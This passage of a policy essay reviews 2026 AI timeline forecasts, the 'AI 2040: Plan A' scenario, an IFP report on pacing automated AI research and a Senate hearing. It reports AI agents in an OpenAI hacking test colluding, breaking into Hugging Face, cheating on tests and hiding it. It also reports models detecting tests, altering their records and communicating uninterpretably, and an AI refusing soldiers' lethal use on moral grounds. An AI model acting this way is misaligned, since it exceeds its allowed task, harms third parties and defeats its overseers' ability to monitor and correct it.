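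Good marks for the scenario's 2025 predictions also don't favour either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected much the same in the short run. The disputed claim is about what follows once AI automates AI research, and predictions about 2025, such as agents that order burritos, don't test it. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether that stage would begin in 2027.

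### The dates move forward again

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, in the same strict sense as in January, also moved about a year and a half earlier. Counting from the January figures, that would put Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029 and Lifland's at around mid-2033.

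The main evidence was METR's revised set of tasks and its results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland settled on 4.5. The team also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

Part of Kokotajlo's revision came from a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder must be. He had assumed that it would need to complete 80% of projects that take a person three years. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his revision came from reducing the requirement. The new requirement may be right, but nobody can check it the way they can check METR's measurements.

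The team gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept saying, publicly and privately, that automated research was near. These researchers know things outsiders don't, but they also work for companies that profit from that belief, so the team was sensible not to rely on them heavily.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. They were somewhat more confident because they had improved the model and relied less heavily on METR's time horizon, also using revenue and measures of AI's help with research.

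Kokotajlo's median for automated coding now fell within Trump's term, and his median for AGI only a few months after it, so an official who had relaxed in January had reason to worry again. But within about a year the forecast had moved two and a half years later and then one and a half years earlier, which gives officials another reason to prefer inexpensive preparations that would be useful on any of these dates.

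### Plan A

On 9 July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced their next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they call "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The scenario itself, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, "only in the nick of time". The agreement has several parts that depend on each other:

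- AI companies make all their research public, so that every government can see what the others' companies are doing and enforce limits.
- Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single one controls the most powerful systems.
- The companies then improve their systems slowly and in the open until they reach superintelligence in 2040.
- The countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could put the other's computing power out of action.

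The last part resembles the stand-off that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in March 2025, except that Larsen and his co-authors want governments to set up the threat deliberately, as the penalty for breaking an agreement. This avoids one of RAND's objections, since an agreement could define the forbidden projects in advance and nobody would have to guess when a rival had gone too far, but an attack on a data centre could still start a war.

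Plan A would publish the research methods that Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep secret. If everyone has the same methods, nobody gains much by stealing them, and a secret breakthrough becomes less likely. But a hidden project would start with everything the open ones had learned and would lack only chips. The plan therefore depends on inspectors' ability to find hidden data centres, which is the subject of one of its supplements.

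Plan A also describes AI 2027 differently. Its introduction says the earlier story predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", and treats both as outcomes to prevent. Even the slowdown ending, once the hopeful one, therefore now counts as a failure. The authors no longer want the right people to win the race. They expect the winner to be unwilling to slow down alone and to have only a small lead, which fits the narrow gap between companies they found in February.

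### From forecasters to advocates

AI 2027 could be defended against critics as only an attempt to be accurate. That defence doesn't work for Plan A, released in July, because it is meant as advice, although it still presents what happens after the agreement as a forecast. On 5 August five people from the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which the project describes as tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

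This makes their advice easier to judge, because readers no longer have to infer it from a story. They also subjected it to what they call "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out, step by step, how a policy could succeed to find where it would fail. Few think tanks do this with their own proposals. Officials might reasonably trust the forecasts a little less, though, now that a short timeline helps the forecasters' own campaign. Aschenbrenner's fund gave him a similar conflict of interest, but his was financial, and Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later while he was writing the plan.

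Plan A uses a concrete calendar in which the deal comes in 2029. In September, Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, so by his estimate the deal has about an even chance of coming too late. The authors would presumably accept this, since they say they want something like Plan A soon because they don't know how much time is left. But the scenario shows governments acting at the last moment and succeeding, which is reassuring to readers who would prefer to wait.

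### Who replied

The most visible response from a policy outlet was Lawfare's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, a returning guest. Kevin Frazier asked him about criticism from others working on AI policy, including Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve. Frazier also asked why Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt Plan A. An interview gives the plan an audience in Washington, but it isn't an endorsement. It is unclear whether any large think tank has published an assessment of the plan.

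A reader, Tóth Csaba, posted a more detailed political criticism under the launch announcement. He admired the work but thought it assumed that by 2028 political leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence and as inseparable from relations with China. He argued that most politicians treat AI and relations with China as unrelated. He pointed to American policy on Iran, Venezuela and Greenland as evidence that even a rivalry everyone considers important doesn't determine what presidents do.

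He also asked why the American government in the story never takes over the AI companies. It has emergency powers over industry, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promises a takeover could win more support than rivals with subtler plans. He doubted that leaders who believe superintelligence is coming and is dangerous would leave it in private hands, while leaders who don't believe this would have no reason to make a deal with China.

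His argument leads back to The Project, which Aschenbrenner expected for much the same reason. The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified, because governments have signed arms-control treaties that bind private manufacturers without nationalising them, and the deal would need only inspection and enforcement. Tóth is right, however, that the hardest part of Plan A is persuading two governments to make the deal, which has to happen before the plan's first notable event.

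### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

The idea of slowing AI research reached a think tank through a different document, the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Later that summer the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, examined the letter in a long report with 23 recommendations.

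IFP splits the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. It finds measurable support only for the first. In one experiment at Anthropic, AI models and two human researchers spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved the result by 97% and the researchers improved it by 23%. The gap is large, but two people is a tiny sample and Anthropic measured the results itself. Anthropic's tests also suggested that its newest models were improving faster than the old trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

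IFP's report predicts slower progress than the AI 2027 team does. It has the time horizon doubling roughly every seven months, while Kokotajlo has it doubling every four. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year takes about eight doublings, which is a little under five years at IFP's rate and a little under three at Kokotajlo's. This difference in doubling time may explain much of the apparent disagreement about danger.

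On the second claim, IFP describes three dangers. New abilities, for instance in virology, might arrive faster than anyone could build defences. Companies might lose control of their models. Or one company might keep for itself a much stronger system than any available to outsiders. IFP calls these dangers hard to evaluate but plausible. It also worries about the public's reaction. Fourteen states were considering a moratorium on data centres, and IFP fears that politicians who panic would do more damage than those who had prepared.

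Its version of pacing is conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff towards selling existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. One possible threshold is an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. IFP says it isn't arguing that the automation so far justifies triggering such a plan. Progress under the plan might still be much faster than in 2026, so it is very different from a ten-year delay.

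The measures it would take at once have to meet five conditions. They should:

1. target only serious and irreversible harms;
2. avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
3. cost little, or bring other benefits, if automated research never arrives;
4. not penalise careful companies and countries;
5. not create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

The third condition is close to the "no regrets" test that Cass-Beggs and da Mota had proposed in Canada. Because of this condition, an organisation that favours innovation could support the list.

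Several of IFP's recommendations would appeal to readers of either scenario. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, whose staff would work inside the leading companies. It also wants better protection for model weights, stricter chip controls, more electricity and an extension of the American lead, which it puts at about eight months. Like Aschenbrenner, IFP wants the lead to provide time to manage the risks, but it warns that the lead may not keep the technology scarce, because training may be getting at least ten times more efficient every year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $10 million two years later.

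The most useful part concerns verification, the problem behind Vance's question about China. IFP thinks a reliable agreement now would require governments to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. It suggests developing cheaper methods, such as a simple power meter. Training a large model makes thousands of chips draw power in coordinated peaks, while answering customers' questions uses less power, and more evenly. An inspector could therefore learn roughly what a data centre was doing without seeing anyone's code. A cheat might disguise one pattern as the other, so the report also proposes building a fully verifiable data centre and offering prizes for tamper-resistant methods. It recommends putting such measures on the agenda of the American government's AI dialogue with China.

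IFP's report responds to the employees' letter but not to either scenario. Its summary, introduction and closing recommendations don't mention AI 2027, Plan A or Aschenbrenner, and its 2028 date for fully automated research comes from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses "situational awareness" in the ordinary sense, as does the report by Egan and colleagues. The IFP report is best treated as a parallel argument. Still, the letter from people inside the companies prompted IFP to take the intelligence explosion more seriously than most think-tank papers of 2025 did.

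It is unclear whether the 2026 reports from RAND, the Federation of American Scientists or the Institute for Security and Technology cite either work, or whether any think tank has written about Situational Awareness again since its forecasts became easier to check.

### Kokotajlo at the Senate

Some members of Congress were already uneasy about AI in the spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April that "took a turn toward the existential". The piece opens with worries ranging from federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots to AI that refuses, on moral grounds, to let soldiers use lethal force.

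Such fears came to focus on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. In July OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents in a test of their hacking skills. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had been looking for ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

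The hearing took place on 30 September before a Senate homeland-security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. The other witnesses were the law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation.

In his five-minute statement, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to get there by automating their own research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn similarly warned that this could happen within two years.

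Kokotajlo then cited the Hugging Face case, in which he said the agents knowingly acted outside their task, even though they had apparently gone through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He compared today's staff to managers of AI employees and said that after automation they would be more like a board of directors, dependent on AI-written explanations of a company they couldn't follow. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

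He expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice, for three reasons. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests are less reliable evidence of how they will act elsewhere. People can rely less on a model's written reasoning. And models are becoming good enough at hacking to alter the records of what they did.

This is stronger evidence than anything in AI 2027, because it happened. It supports the parts of the story in which AI systems work together, exceed their instructions and hide what they did. It gives much less support to the idea that a system like Agent-4 would patiently pursue its own aims for months. According to Painter, these agents were trying to beat a test, and investigators could reconstruct what they had done. Kokotajlo fears that nobody will be able to do this with a more capable system, and we can't tell from one caught swarm whether he is right.

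He asked for far more openness about the AI industry. He said there had been several rogue swarms, and that METR had been able to investigate only one of the incidents, with six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development. He suggested 10% as an example, with the rest going to useful products, safety research and lower prices.

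Cutting research's share from half to a tenth would leave researchers with a fifth of their current computing power. If the companies' total kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year, researchers would regain their current amount after about 17 months, though they would still have only a fifth of what they would have had without the cap. The cap would therefore delay automation without preventing it. It would also require the government to know how each company used its chips, so his second request depends partly on his first.

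| | Plan A | IFP | Kokotajlo's spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A deal in 2029 in the story, sooner if possible | Prepare now, redirect research only above a threshold | Intervene now |
| Openness | All AI research becomes public | Voluntary technical data, with legal duties to report on risk | Much more openness about the industry |
| Computing power | Slow, monitored growth until 2040 | Shifts to products and safety above a threshold | Research share falls to perhaps 10% |
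| China | A party to the deal | Dialogue and verification, alongside chip controls | No mention |

His spoken statement didn't name AI 2027 or Plan A, or mention China. He asked for measures that the United States could take alone, which was probably sensible in a five-minute statement. But he had spent a year preparing an answer to the objection that senators were most likely to raise, and he left it out.

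Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because a slowdown would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't follow. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was sure it wouldn't. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Vance had posed the same point as a question sixteen months earlier. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was doubtful, arguing that a Chinese government that restricts the internet and social media so severely is unlikely to let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy. Liu reports that Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", meaning that they already did.

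Gallego's point is a useful correction to much of what officials have said since 2024, because China has its own reasons to want AI under control. That doesn't mean Beijing would slow its research, since a government can forbid companies to release uncontrolled agents and still pay them to build better ones.

Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, which preferred voluntary commitments. A viewer commenting under Kokotajlo's statement took Kokotajlo to mean that liability is necessary but insufficient, because the reward for reaching AGI first is so large and penalties come so late. That objection is a good one if the harm is extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. But Hawley's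 rule would probably make companies more careful about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

When a House committee discussed superintelligence in June 2025, nobody mentioned AI 2027 or its authors. This time its lead author, Kokotajlo, made his argument to senators himself, without needing a think tank to restate it. But the hearing was about rogue agents, and it is unclear whether he would have testified if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, which was also Kokotajlo's first request. According to Krishnan, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.
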